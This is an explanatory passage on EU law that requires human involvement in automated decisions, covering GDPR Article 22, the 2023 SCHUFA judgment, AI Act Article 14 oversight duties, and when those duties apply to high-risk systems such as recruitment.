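When cases concern people rather than research papers, the law may require human involvement whatever the error rate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, but under the contract and consent exceptions people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. An employer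 would normally need one of these exceptions to let a model reject job applicants without review when its confidence is above the cutoff, even if people review every applicant below it. Nominal review may not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, which includes recognising the tendency to rely too much on their output and being able to override it. It doesn't generally require a person to review each decision, so unreviewed acceptance could be compatible with it, but complying with Article 14 would not remove the duties under the GDPR. Article 22 already applies, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and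 education, including Article 14, will apply only from 2 December 2027, after an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, member states have agreed a negotiating position on wider changes to the GDPR, but talks with the European Parliament can begin only once it has adopted its own.
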